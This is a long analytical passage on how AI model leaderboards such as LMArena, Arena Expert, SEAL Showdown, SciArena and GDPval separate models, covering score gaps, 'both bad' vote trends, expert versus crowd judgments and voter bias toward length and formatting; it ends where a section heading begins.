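If voters can no longer tell the best models apart, the scores at the top of the ranking should be close together, as they are in Arena's text ranking. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site that republishes the rankings every week, listed the top ten text models for 5 to 11 October with scores from 1525 to 1494. With a 31-point lead, the first model would win about 54 percent of decisive votes against the tenth. Scores are further apart in web development, where voters compare two working websites. The top ten there ranged from 1813 to 1674, and a 139-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 69 percent.

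This contrast suggests that voters separate strong models well when they can see the result and poorly when they can only read about it. But the size of the contrast has changed a lot since October.

### Gaps at the top

| Week in 2026 | Text, first to tenth | Leader's win rate against tenth | Web development, first to tenth | Leader's win rate against tenth |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 5–11 October | 1525–1494 (31 points) | 54% | 1813–1674 (139 points) | 69% |
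| 9–15 November | 1526–1497 (29 points) | 54% | 1838–1704 (134 points) | 68% |
| 16–22 November | 1527–1501 (26 points) | 54% | 1824–1743 (81 points) | 61% |
| 23–29 November | 1527–1501 (26 points) | 54% | 1822–1745 (77 points) | 61% |

According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the web development gap had fallen to little more than half of October's by the last week of November. Most of the fall came in a single week, when IT之家 reported four new models between fifth and ninth place. These displaced weaker models and raised the tenth-place score from 1704 to 1743. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because the models changed, not because voters had suddenly lost the ability to judge websites.

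At the start of September, IT之家 reported that the top ten text models were within about 15 points of each other. By October the spread had doubled, mainly because Google's Gemini 4 Argon had taken first place. The nine models below it were still within 13 points of each other.

Luck also affects the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 led web development by 23 points in IT之家's table for 9 to 15 November, when it had only 1,215 votes. Two weeks later it had 2,159 votes and led by 2 points.

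Comparing the same models in both rankings is fairer. Five models appear at the same setting in both late November tables: Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Their scores span 44 points in text and 111 in web development, so the highest-scoring model would beat the lowest about 56 percent of the time in text and 65 percent in web development. Votes still separate these models more in web development than in text, but the difference is smaller than in the October figures.

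How well votes separate models also depends on the margins of error. If the errors are independent, the late November scores differ by more than chance would explain in about 22 of the 45 pairs among the top ten text models, and in about as many among the top ten in web development. The gaps are narrower in text, but the top ten text models had about 297,000 votes between them, counting a battle once for each model in it, while the top ten in web development had about 41,000. Voters can therefore still separate strong models in text, but it takes about seven times as many votes as in web development.

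Of the 23 pairs of text models that remain too close to call, 15 are between the six Anthropic models in fifth to tenth place, which lie within 6 points of each other. Companies differ more than the top ten suggests. OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen of the text ranking that Arena published on 22 November, so its best model was at least 34 points behind Google's. In web development, OpenAI had four of the top ten models.

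### Why web development spreads models further

Voters in the web development arena can try out what the models made. *Text Arena (Coding)*, from the AI research organization Epoch AI, reports that an earlier version of this arena ran each model's code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and showed the voter the resulting application even if it contained errors. This let voters who could not read code notice problems such as a button that did nothing.

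Programming questions in the text arena don't produce such wide gaps. The top ten models on coding prompts in October were within 22 points of each other, from 1562 to 1540, so the leader would beat the tenth only 53 percent of the time. In Arena's ranking for software and IT prompts on 22 November, which drew on 3.1 million votes, the top six were within 11 points. A technical subject is therefore not enough to separate the models.

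This supports the idea that visible results matter, but the tasks also differ in size, which is another possible explanation. Many programming questions in a chat need only a short function or an explanation, which every leading model can supply, while a complete website leaves more room for one model to do better. Arena (2026) described its web development tasks in June as including work that requires several steps of reasoning and tool use.

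Web development scores have also risen quickly. The top score in LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) was 1511 on 9 January, 1654 in June and 1822 in late November. If Arena kept the scale fixed, November's leader would beat January's about 86 percent of the time. When models improve that fast, those released a few months apart get very different scores, regardless of who votes. In January, the top nine models already spanned 115 points.

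Arena also seems to apply style control to text scores but not to web development scores, so an attractive page keeps its full advantage. The gaps between models' scores would differ too if text and web development votes had different shares of ties. Arena could isolate the effect of seeing the result by showing some voters the running websites and others only the code from the same battles.

People who work with models for longer seem to find larger differences between them. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) uses sessions in which people had AI agents do coding work. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led that index by 107 points. On the same day, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking for software prompts by one point, and Claude Fable 5.2 was not in the top six. The two leads are not strictly comparable, because the index may use a different point scale and agents do different work from chatbots.

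All these gaps are evidence of how well votes separate the models. Votes on websites are probably also a more valid measure than votes on text of whether the product runs. They are less useful for judging whether it is safe, because a site that leaks its users' passwords can look and work like one that doesn't. A wide gap may come from better design alone, and a narrow one may mean that both models are usually right.

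### Agreement with tests that have known answers

Comparing votes with tests that have an answer key is one way to check their validity. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken more than one, and gives higher scores to models that do better on harder benchmarks. It left out Elo-style rankings because the index requires results between 0 and 1, so votes don't directly affect the index.

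Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 1504 in Arena's text ranking in October, but they are about 7 points apart on Epoch's index. Opus 4.6 had about 79,000 votes and Fable 5 about 40,000, so a shortage of votes does not explain the tie. The margin of error on the difference between their Arena scores is only about 5 points, which means voters must be splitting almost evenly. The two were also nearly tied on coding prompts, at 1550 and 1551.

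The tie could be correct for everyday chat even if one model is much better at hard problems. If one battle in ten involves a problem hard enough to expose the difference, and the better model wins 60 percent of those battles and half of the rest, it would win 51 percent overall and lead by 7 points. If voters noticed the better answer in only half of the hard battles, the lead would shrink to 3.5 points, too small to detect with these margins of error. Epoch may also have tested the models at a different reasoning effort from the "high" setting in Arena's list. Reasoning effort can matter a great deal, as in Arena's November ranking of agents, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19.1 percent at its maximum setting and 13.9 percent at "high".

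Other parts of the text ranking also look odd as a measure of capability. A version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 is 101st, ahead of o3 and the "high" settings of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI built to reason through problems before answering. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, emphasizing coding and multi-step reasoning. In late November it had 1482 points, about 20 fewer than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Voters may have missed real improvements, but the newer models may also be worse at conversation. The age of ChatGPT-4o's votes could matter too, since many probably come from 2025, when people asked different questions.

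In a blog post, Goedecke argues that beyond a certain level people are bad at judging the content of AI answers. He writes that people could easily see GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, but that the Claude Sonnet models did poorly on the leaderboard in 2024 even though many people considered them the best available. His explanation fits the tie between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, but so does the simpler explanation that both models handle ordinary requests well. Arena reports that expert prompts separate leading models better than general ones, which would be surprising if people could not judge difficult answers at all.

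Votes can also miss a weakness because few people think to test for it. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a conference talk that draws on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) describes a test of about 155 nonsense questions. One asks how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. A Claude Sonnet model replied that this could not be measured meaningfully. A Gemini model objected at first, then called both habits strong indicators of a team's engineering culture.

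An AI judge graded the answers, and Gostev also read responses himself. The GPT and Gemini models he tested accepted the nonsense about half the time. OpenAI's and Google's results went up and down from one release to the next, although their Arena scores had risen steadily. Extra reasoning sometimes made a model more likely to accept a false premise. Arena visitors probably ask few questions like these, so a model can rise in the ranking without learning to reject them.

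Known-answer tests don't agree perfectly with each other either. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A valid arena could therefore disagree with any single benchmark fairly often.

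A high correlation would not prove much about the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that correlations look higher when a comparison covers models released years apart, because those models differ on almost any task. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 100 Arena points across models, and charm unrelated to ability adds variation with a standard deviation of 20. Scores and ability would then correlate at 0.98. Among top models whose ability varies by only 10 points, the same variation in charm would reduce the correlation to 0.45. The text ranking covers 427 models, from StableLM to Gemini 4 Carbon, so almost any sensible test would agree with its overall order.

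The most useful study would calculate the correlation every few months, using only models near the top at the time, but nobody seems to have published one. *What is LMArena actually measuring*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, found that Arena scores had risen in a nearly straight line over time, but concluded that it was unclear what they were measuring. Steady gains in either accuracy or charm would produce such a line.

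### The same models over time

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether voters change over time. They took Chatbot Arena's public record from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only the battles between two fixed models. These were either dated versions that companies present as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or open models with a single published set of weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. The researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times, so differences in quality between pairs could not produce a trend.

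The both-bad rate, the share of votes that reject both answers, averaged 17.1 percent. For the same pair of models, it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. By August 2024, the rate was 17.8 points higher than it would have been for the same pairs in May 2023.

Voters cast 92 percent of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that circulated for only about two months. The long trend therefore combines many short, overlapping ones. But 14 pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the both-bad rate rose in every one, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent on average.

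The additional rejections replaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time. That share did not change on average in 2024, and the 95 percent interval for its total change between January and mid-August was about 2 points in either direction. It had been 4 to 6 points higher in May 2023, when there were fewer votes, on a small set of early models.

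An increase in "both bad" votes can still narrow the gaps between Arena scores if the operator counts those votes as ties, as Arena's older code did. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. It leads by 83 points if 70 percent of votes are decisive, but by only 66 if 56 percent are, even though voters' preferences between the two models haven't changed. That drop in decisive votes is about as large as the one Chen and colleagues found over those months of 2024. So narrow gaps at the top of a ranking can come from voters who dislike both answers as well as from voters who can't tell the difference.

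### Whether the voters really became stricter

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways to rule out other causes. The both-bad rate rose in all 28, and the result was statistically uncertain in only one. The table gives some of these results and some of the team's comparisons between voters.

| Comparison | Monthly rise in the both-bad rate, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
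| Same pair, adjusting for prompt language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| New voters' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

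They checked answer length because a company can alter a fixed model's behavior by giving it different hidden instructions, which would often make its answers longer or shorter. They checked the voting page because a new layout might change which button people press. Developers changed the page 56 times during the study, and the rate kept rising between changes.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so the arrival of stricter people cannot fully explain the change. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues identified voters by a code derived from their network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.

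The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI, on the site or elsewhere. Voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so the change was gradual. Of the 18 fixed models with enough votes, 17 appeared to get worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other models' battles, the average fell to 0.19. An arena could therefore estimate how much its voters' standards had changed by keeping a few old models in circulation.

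The case is weakest on the prompts. The public record doesn't include their text, only labels such as "complexity" and "problem solving" that an AI model assigned. People may have asked harder questions within each label as they learned what chatbots could do. The cleanest check would use identical prompts, but Chen and colleagues could only select prompts marked in the record as frequently repeated. Their estimate for those prompts was similar, at 1.61, but too imprecise to rule out no change.

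The votes also can't show whether people wanted more from an answer or looked at it more carefully. Votes would have become a better guide to correctness if voters in 2024 were catching mistakes that voters in 2023 had missed, but not if they were bored with answers that had once impressed them.

The steady two-thirds share is good evidence that votes continued to separate models, at least those with ratings far apart. That share corresponds to a gap of about 120 points, more than four times the distance from first to tenth in the text ranking of November 2026. It isn't evidence that voters picked the better model, because Chen and colleagues used the same votes to decide which model was stronger. If voters had preferred polished wrong answers throughout, the more polished model would have counted as the stronger one, and its share would have been just as steady. The record also ends in August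 2024, just before the first reasoning models reached the public.

### Why fewer voters now reject both answers

Newer figures seem to contradict the finding that voters have become harder to please. Gostev calculated how often voters rated both answers bad in battles between the top 25 models. The rate was about 17 to 20 percent before reasoning models, about 12 percent after OpenAI released o1, and about 9 percent in his latest data, from early 2026. He also selected about 40,000 expert prompts from nearly six million. For those about software, the rate fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

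Both findings can be true because Chen and colleagues kept the models the same, while Gostev's top 25 changed as better models arrived. The both-bad rate falls when answers improve and rises when voters demand more. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the two effects almost cancelled out. Across all battles, Chen and colleagues found a both-bad rate of 19.4 percent in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last, even though the average model in the last month would be expected to score 78 percent against the average model in the first. The rate for unchanged pairs rose by 17.8 points, so better models must have lowered the overall rate by roughly 17 points.

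After that, models appear to have improved faster than standards rose, though standards may also have stopped rising. If standards had kept rising by 1.71 points a month until March 2026, voters would by then be rejecting both answers in about half of battles between typical 2024 models. Arena could check this by including some of those models in battles again.

Part of the decline may have come from mistakes becoming harder to see, because voters reject both answers only after noticing something wrong with them. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved more incorrect programs after training had made the model's code harder to follow. A both-bad rate of 9 percent therefore means that voters found at least one answer acceptable in 91 percent of battles, not that at least one answer was correct.

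Gostev's breakdown by subject provides some evidence that the improvement is real. In mathematics, where people can often check an answer, the rate began at about 25 to 27 percent and fell substantially. It fell less in creative writing, and among expert prompts it fell less in medicine, finance and law than in quantitative subjects. Gostev suggests that developers may have focused less on those professions when training their models. He also warns that later prompts may be harder because people now ask for more, such as more elaborate computer games.

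The both-bad rate helps explain the narrow gaps between models in text. If voters find an acceptable answer in nine battles out of ten, many of their choices are probably between two good answers, and small differences in taste decide the result. The rate does not measure how well voters tell models apart, because a voter who rejects both answers has not said which is worse.

The both-bad rate will be harder to track now that Arena starts some battles from direct chats. These battles produce only decisive votes, so counting them would lower the rate even if the answers and voters stayed the same. Anyone comparing later figures with Gostev's 9 percent would have to exclude these battles.

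## Choosing whose questions and whose votes count

The cheapest way to get more information from an arena's votes is to keep the same crowd but count only some of its votes. LMArena selects votes by question, with a separate ranking for prompts that seem to need specialist knowledge. Scale AI selected votes by voter in its rival arena, SEAL Showdown, which it could do because it knew its voters' occupations. Some newer arenas recruit specialists instead, which costs more.

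### How Arena Expert selects prompts

LMArena launched Arena Expert, its ranking for expert prompts, in November 2025. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each prompt's reasoning and framing look like those of an expert in the field. It doesn't use the chatbots' answers or any information about the person asking. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, about 5.5 percent of prompts qualify. The company concedes that these labels are probably noisier and less strict than human experts' would be. It also released 5,000 expert conversations, so outsiders can see what kinds of questions qualify.

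An older filter, Arena Hard, accepts prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, such as complexity, specificity and domain knowledge. About a third of all prompts pass, including most expert prompts. The expert prompts that fail make up 1.7 percent of all prompts and are typically advanced questions on nontechnical subjects.

Discarding 94.5 percent of the votes makes the margins of error about four times as wide. In the first expert ranking, the margins for the top 30 models ranged from 12 to 36 points. Random error can also push scores apart, so LMArena compared the expert prompts with random samples with the same number of votes. The scores were still more spread out on expert prompts, where the top 30 models spanned 84 points, compared with 66 on hard prompts and 56 on ordinary prompts. An 84-point gap means the first model would beat the thirtieth in 62 percent of decisive votes,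 compared with 58 percent on ordinary prompts.

### Two models that tie on ordinary prompts

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert scores of 139 models in December 2025, using style control. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440, so Opus would win about 65 percent of decisive votes between them.

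Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only a week earlier, so the size of this lead is uncertain. If both expert scores had a margin of 36 points, the widest in the November ranking, the margin on the gap would be about 51 points, and Opus 4.5 would still be clearly ahead.

Reasoning models also did better on expert prompts. The 42 reasoning models gained a median of 15 points relative to their general scores, while the other 97 models lost a median of 9. The 24-point difference between the groups does not depend on how LMArena aligned the two scales, although the size of each group's gain or loss does.

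This difference doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups differ in other ways. Many of the models without reasoning are older, and those from Google include its small open Gemma models, which lost an average of 48 points. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and 52 with it.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to the higher standards of experts. That explanation assumes that experts cast the votes.

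### Whether people who ask hard questions can judge the answers

LMArena wrote in December that Arena Expert included only prompts from "expert users", and a help page (Arena, 2026) describes them as "created by expert contributors". The method doesn't support either description, because the classifier labels each question without any information about its author's training. In the original announcement, LMArena was more careful, saying only that it estimated the prompts came from people at the forefront of their fields.

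Some of LMArena's examples could easily have come from people still learning the subject. In one, the user asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria (stable outcomes in games) exist, which a student is more likely to ask than a game theorist. In another, the user asks whether all organisms have exactly three kinds of ribosomal RNA, then acknowledges that eukaryotes have four. That person knew enough to recognize the correction but might have missed a subtler error.

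In a third example, the user asks the chatbot to act as an expert contract lawyer and draft a clause for the buyer of an old house in New South Wales. A lawyer might write this prompt, but so might the buyer. Users are often advised to tell a chatbot to act as an expert to get better answers, and doing so can make the prompt itself sound more expert.

The wider gaps between models don't show that these voters can judge the answers, because gaps can also widen when voters know less. In the earlier example, the more accurate model led by 14 points when voters could check half the battles, but trailed by 42 when they could check none. Moving from easy questions to hard ones could therefore triple the gap and put the less accurate model first.

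Better evidence comes from a comparison with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks that relies on expert annotators. GDPval ranks five of the models in the order Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. Arena Expert gives the same order, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro is 4 points ahead of GPT-5, well within the margins of error. This assumes that OpenAI tested the reasoning version of Opus 4.1, but LMArena did not know which version OpenAI used. The version without reasoning scored 24 points lower on Arena Expert and would rank third of the five.

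The filter also seems to have improved the order of two models. When LMArena ranked models on prompts of all difficulty levels, with eight occupational fields weighted equally, a version of ChatGPT-4o was 22 points above Grok 4. On expert prompts Grok 4 was ahead, as it was in GDPval. Five models are too few to prove much, but agreement with expert judgments is evidence of validity, unlike wider gaps.

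### Occupational categories

LMArena also sorts prompts into 23 occupational categories, adapted from the US government's classification of jobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to one category, several or none. About 28 percent of prompts concern software and IT, 25 percent writing and language, and 17 percent the sciences. Eight of the largest categories, including medicine and law, have their own leaderboards.

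These labels describe the subject of a question, not the occupation of the person asking. LMArena's examples for farming, fishing and forestry include when to plant cucumbers in New Hampshire and which state is best for catching lobster. A home gardener can ask the first question, just as a patient can ask a medical one.

This may explain why GPT-4o scored highly in medicine and healthcare even though it lost more points than most models on expert prompts. If most of the votes in medicine come from patients, a model that explains things in a friendly way could do well there even if doctors would prefer another. The medical ranking could still be useful to patients who want a clear explanation, but it would not show which models doctors prefer.

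### What Scale knew about its voters

Scale had its users' resumes, so it could estimate how many professionals were asking such questions. The company sells human-labeled data to AI developers and hires people to produce it on its Outlier platform. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that used the same people as voters. Gu (2025) argued in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that other public leaderboards relied on hobbyists and that their operators knew too little about these voters.

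Scale gave its contributors a free chat application with leading models. During a conversation, the application sometimes offered a comparison between the current model's answer and a rival model's. Contributors could skip any comparison or opt out of voting altogether. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quoted a Scale product manager as saying that participation was unpaid and that contributors saw the free access to models as a perk.

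Optional voting probably reduced careless votes. But users had to decide whether to skip before they saw the answers, so skipping did not help those who read the answers and couldn't tell which was better.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a well-educated group of voters, 56.6 percent of whom had an advanced or professional degree. That figure makes them seem more specialized than they were, because most of these people were "professionals", which the report defines to include anyone with a bachelor's degree who works in a professional field. Only 21.3 percent were in the graduate category. Most prompts needed no more than a high school or undergraduate education to answer.

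In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 583,043 prompts from ordinary chats, using a language model to sort users into 12 professions by their latest job title. Healthcare professionals wrote only 11 percent of the questions about health, and legal professionals wrote only 3.7 percent of those about law. Software and IT professionals wrote 30 percent of the questions about technology. If Arena's visitors are similar, laypeople cast most of the votes in its medical and legal rankings.

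Professionals ask harder questions. Gu and colleagues classified 61 percent of healthcare professionals' health questions and 51 percent of legal professionals' legal questions as highly difficult, meaning that someone would need an advanced degree to answer them. But there are so many more laypeople that they may still ask most of the hard questions. The table shows what share of the hard questions would come from professionals if 10 or 20 percent of laypeople's questions were hard.

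| Share of laypeople's questions that are hard | Hard health questions from professionals | Hard legal questions from professionals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 43% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 9% |

If professionals can check 70 percent of the answers to hard questions and laypeople 10 percent, professionals would have to ask at least 46 percent of the questions for the more accurate model to lead in the earlier example. All four figures in the table are lower than that. Arena Expert may do better, because it accepts fewer prompts and looks for expert framing as well as difficulty. But laypeople outnumber professionals, so its filter would have to reject laypeople's questions much more often than professionals'.

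### Do professionals prefer different models?

Gu and colleagues also tested whether voters' professions affected their votes in 108,176 battles. They measured how much the rating model's predictions improved when they added separate preferences for each profession. If profession made no difference, their test statistic would average 209, but it was 393, which is far too high to be chance. When they also controlled for the topic of the prompt, it fell to 305, so roughly half of the apparent effect came from professions asking about different subjects.

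This shows that professions differ, but not by how much. The average profession had about 9,000 battles. The size of the test implies 20 models, so each would have had around 900 battles per profession and a margin of error of about 23 points.

In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated all four models in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family higher than other users did. Engineers are more likely to notice faulty code, so their votes may be a better guide to whether code works. But engineers also asked different questions. Software and IT professionals wrote half of the questions about managing large-scale computing infrastructure, for example, but only 22 percent of those about spreadsheets. Engineers may have rated Claude higher because it was better at the tasks they brought.

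Choosing educated voters is also a poor substitute for choosing difficult questions. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a November 2025 post, reported that GPT-5 ranked lower the more reasoning effort it used. With style control, it was 14th of 22 models at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. In LMArena's expert ranking that month, the high-effort version was sixth.

Both results can be right, because most of Showdown's prompts were everyday requests. Scale had found earlier that extended reasoning helped Claude models on difficult prompts but made little difference on easy ones. But GPT-5 also lost to most opponents when Scale asked people to write prompts specifically to test it, so easy prompts may not be the whole explanation.

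### Scale's commercial interest

Scale had a commercial interest in promoting a leaderboard based on known professionals, because it sells AI developers access to such people. Its launch announcement ended with an offer to match customers with "the right experts".

The company promised never to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking. It also promised to wait 60 days before sharing similar data. Gu presented the delay as a way to keep developers from tuning their models to the leaderboard. The delay would protect against tuning to recent prompts, but developers could still learn voters' lasting preferences from older data.

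Meta, which makes some of the ranked models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025. There is no obvious sign that this helped Meta. Its Llama 4 Maverick shared last place at launch and again in the ranking Scale published in March 2026.

Showdown seems to have ended since then. Scale Labs, the company's research site, did not include it among its leaderboards in October 2026.

### When experts and the crowd judge the same answers

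Showdown could not fully separate how professionals vote from what they ask. Doing so requires experts and ordinary users to judge the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an August preprint, used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

Because the two experts disagreed half of the time, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers reached different verdicts in 23.6 percent of these. They chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent, and in the other 14.4 percent one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

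These disagreements don't prove that the crowd was wrong, because the comparison has no answer key. The experts also often disagreed with each other, which suggests that many choices were matters of taste. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, even though their votes differed often enough that the choice of voters might have been expected to change the ranking.

Suppose the crowd judges 1,000 battles between models A and B, and experts then reverse 92 of its votes, about the rate Jha found. They switch 60 votes from A to B and 32 from B to A, so A loses 28 votes overall.

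| Crowd's votes, A to B | A's lead with the crowd | Experts' votes, A to B | A's lead with experts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 to 400 | +70 points | 572 to 428 | +50 points |
| 510 to 490 | +7 points | 482 to 518 | −13 points |

If A starts with 600 votes, it stays ahead after losing 28. It would still have 508 votes if all 92 of the experts' switches had favored B. If A starts with 510, losing 28 votes puts B ahead. Had the experts switched 46 votes each way, they would have disagreed with the crowd just as often, but A would have kept its lead in both cases.

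This cancellation doesn't help a developer who trains a model on individual votes, because each reversed vote teaches the model the opposite preference. AI judges may not bring the labels closer to the experts' either. All three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

### Why a longer leaderboard is less stable

The six models in MultiPref kept their order partly because they were few and fairly far apart. Replacing the crowd's votes with the experts' typically changed the gap between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points (the standard deviation). If two neighboring models are 4 points apart, they have about a 6 percent chance of changing places. With p as that chance and K as the number of evenly spaced models, the chance that at least one pair changes places is roughly

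1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

With six models, the chance that at least one neighboring pair swaps places is about 28 percent. Fitting more models into the same range of win rates puts them closer together and creates more pairs that can swap. With 10 models, each neighboring pair has about a 20 percent chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap is 86 percent. With 20 models, the chance of at least one swap is over 99.9 percent.

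Jha supports this calculation by repeatedly resampling the MultiPref comparisons, which also changed the order 28 percent of the time. But the match is less reassuring because the calculation assumes evenly spaced models, and the real ones were unevenly spaced. The closest pair was only 0.8 points apart and, by Jha's estimate, had a 38 percent chance of swapping, so the chance that at least one pair swaps can't be lower than that. With the actual gaps, the formula gives about 60 percent, more than twice the resampling rate. It may therefore exaggerate how easily a ranking changes, although closely spaced models remain more likely to swap.

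The size of any change in scores matters more than whether two nearly equal models swap places. For evenly matched models, a difference of 2.6 percentage points in win rate corresponds to about 18 Arena points. In late November 2026, the top ten text models were all within 26 points of each other. If experts and the crowd disagreed as much about these models as they did about the six in MultiPref, an expert vote could reorder much of the top ten. The difference might be smaller, though, because today's leading models may be more alike than those six.

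## Running an arena with specialist judges

An arena that recruits specialists has to decide whom to admit, how to match them to questions, how many should judge each battle, how long they should spend and how much to pay them. Three projects have made these choices differently. In SciArena, researchers vote on answers to their own questions about the scientific literature. In Ideation Arena, researchers compare AI-written research proposals. In GDPval, professionals compare AI work with work by someone in their own occupation.

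### Three designs

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026 and offered 47 models. When a user asks a question, the site searches a large collection of papers and gives the 30 most relevant excerpts to two models, which each write a cited answer. Another model then removes the formatting so that headings and bold text can't influence votes. Because both models work from the same excerpts, the votes compare how well they read and summarize papers but don't test their ability to find them. If the search misses an important paper, both answers will probably miss it.

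*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published computer science paper and asks for a new method based on that material alone. A panel of 105 researchers compared proposals from 24 systems in more than 6,000 battles. Fourteen of the systems were plain language models, and ten were agents, which put a model through several rounds of drafting and review. For overall quality, the researchers chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

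*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks, which professionals based on their own work, take seven hours on average. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans as examples. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a human. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work at least as good as the human's. GDPval compares models with people instead of each other, so it is not quite an arena.

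### Whom to admit

SciArena's first 102 judges were graduate students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site is now open to anyone, and a public vote counts if the voter accepts the terms of use and passes an automatic check borrowed from Chatbot Arena. The check compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags people whose votes are too unusual. It can catch someone promoting a weak model, but not someone guessing between two evenly matched ones, and it doesn't test whether the voter knows the subject.

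Three SciArena researchers each reviewed 50 public votes to see whether they were sensible. They couldn't judge 17 of the 150 because they didn't know the subject well enough, which shows that expertise in one science doesn't qualify someone to judge another. Of the other 133, they considered 74 percent clearly reasonable, 17 percent debatable and 9 percent wrong. They apparently knew how each person had voted, which makes a vote easier to accept than if they had judged the answers blind.

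GDPval had the strictest requirements. Its experts needed at least four years in the occupation and had 14 on average. Patwardhan and colleagues report that applicants went through resume screening and an AI-assisted interview, and that only about one in ten was accepted. Graders also completed a questionnaire about their occupation.

### Matching judges to questions

SciArena's users usually know what they want from an answer because they wrote the question. But about a third of the questions are requests to explain a concept, and people often ask for explanations of things they don't understand. GDPval avoids this problem by having one professional write the task and others grade the results.

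Ideation Arena assigns each battle to a judge who has claimed expertise in its topic. The match can be loose, because the average judge claimed nearly five of the eight broad areas of computer science, and 89 of the 105 claimed natural language processing. Judges had to assess novelty without consulting other papers or the web, which keeps the conditions equal but prevents them from checking whether somebody has already published the idea.

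### What specialists respond to

SciArena offers some evidence that researchers pay attention to the content of citations. Zhao and colleagues had a language model label the citations in 3,000 SciArena battles and added the labels to a Bradley-Terry fit. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant and contradicting citations together had one of −0.154. The total number of citations had little effect, with a coefficient of 0.039. In the earlier study of web search by Miroyan and colleagues, that coefficient was 0.209, and voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

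Researchers may have recognized the cited papers or opened them. But SciArena's answers cite only academic papers, which may be easier for its voters to evaluate than a mix of blogs and news sites. An answer that misuses its sources may also have other faults that lose it votes.

Specialists still seem to prefer longer answers. SciArena's coefficient for length is 0.141, a little over half of Chatbot Arena's. In Ideation Arena, when two systems were within 100 points of each other, judges chose the longer proposal 55.8 percent of the time.

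Layout may matter too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14 percent of GDPval comparisons when the task called for plain text, but 48 percent when it called for slides. The Decoder thought neat formatting had probably influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks differ in occupation and kind of work, so layout may explain only part of the difference. Good layout is also part of the job when a client asks for slides.

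GDPval's graders explained their choices in writing. An automatic analysis of these explanations found that factual errors counted against the four leading models in 2 to 3 percent of samples, and missing content in 4 to 8 percent. Factual errors may have been rare, or the graders may have missed some.

### Measuring agreement between judges

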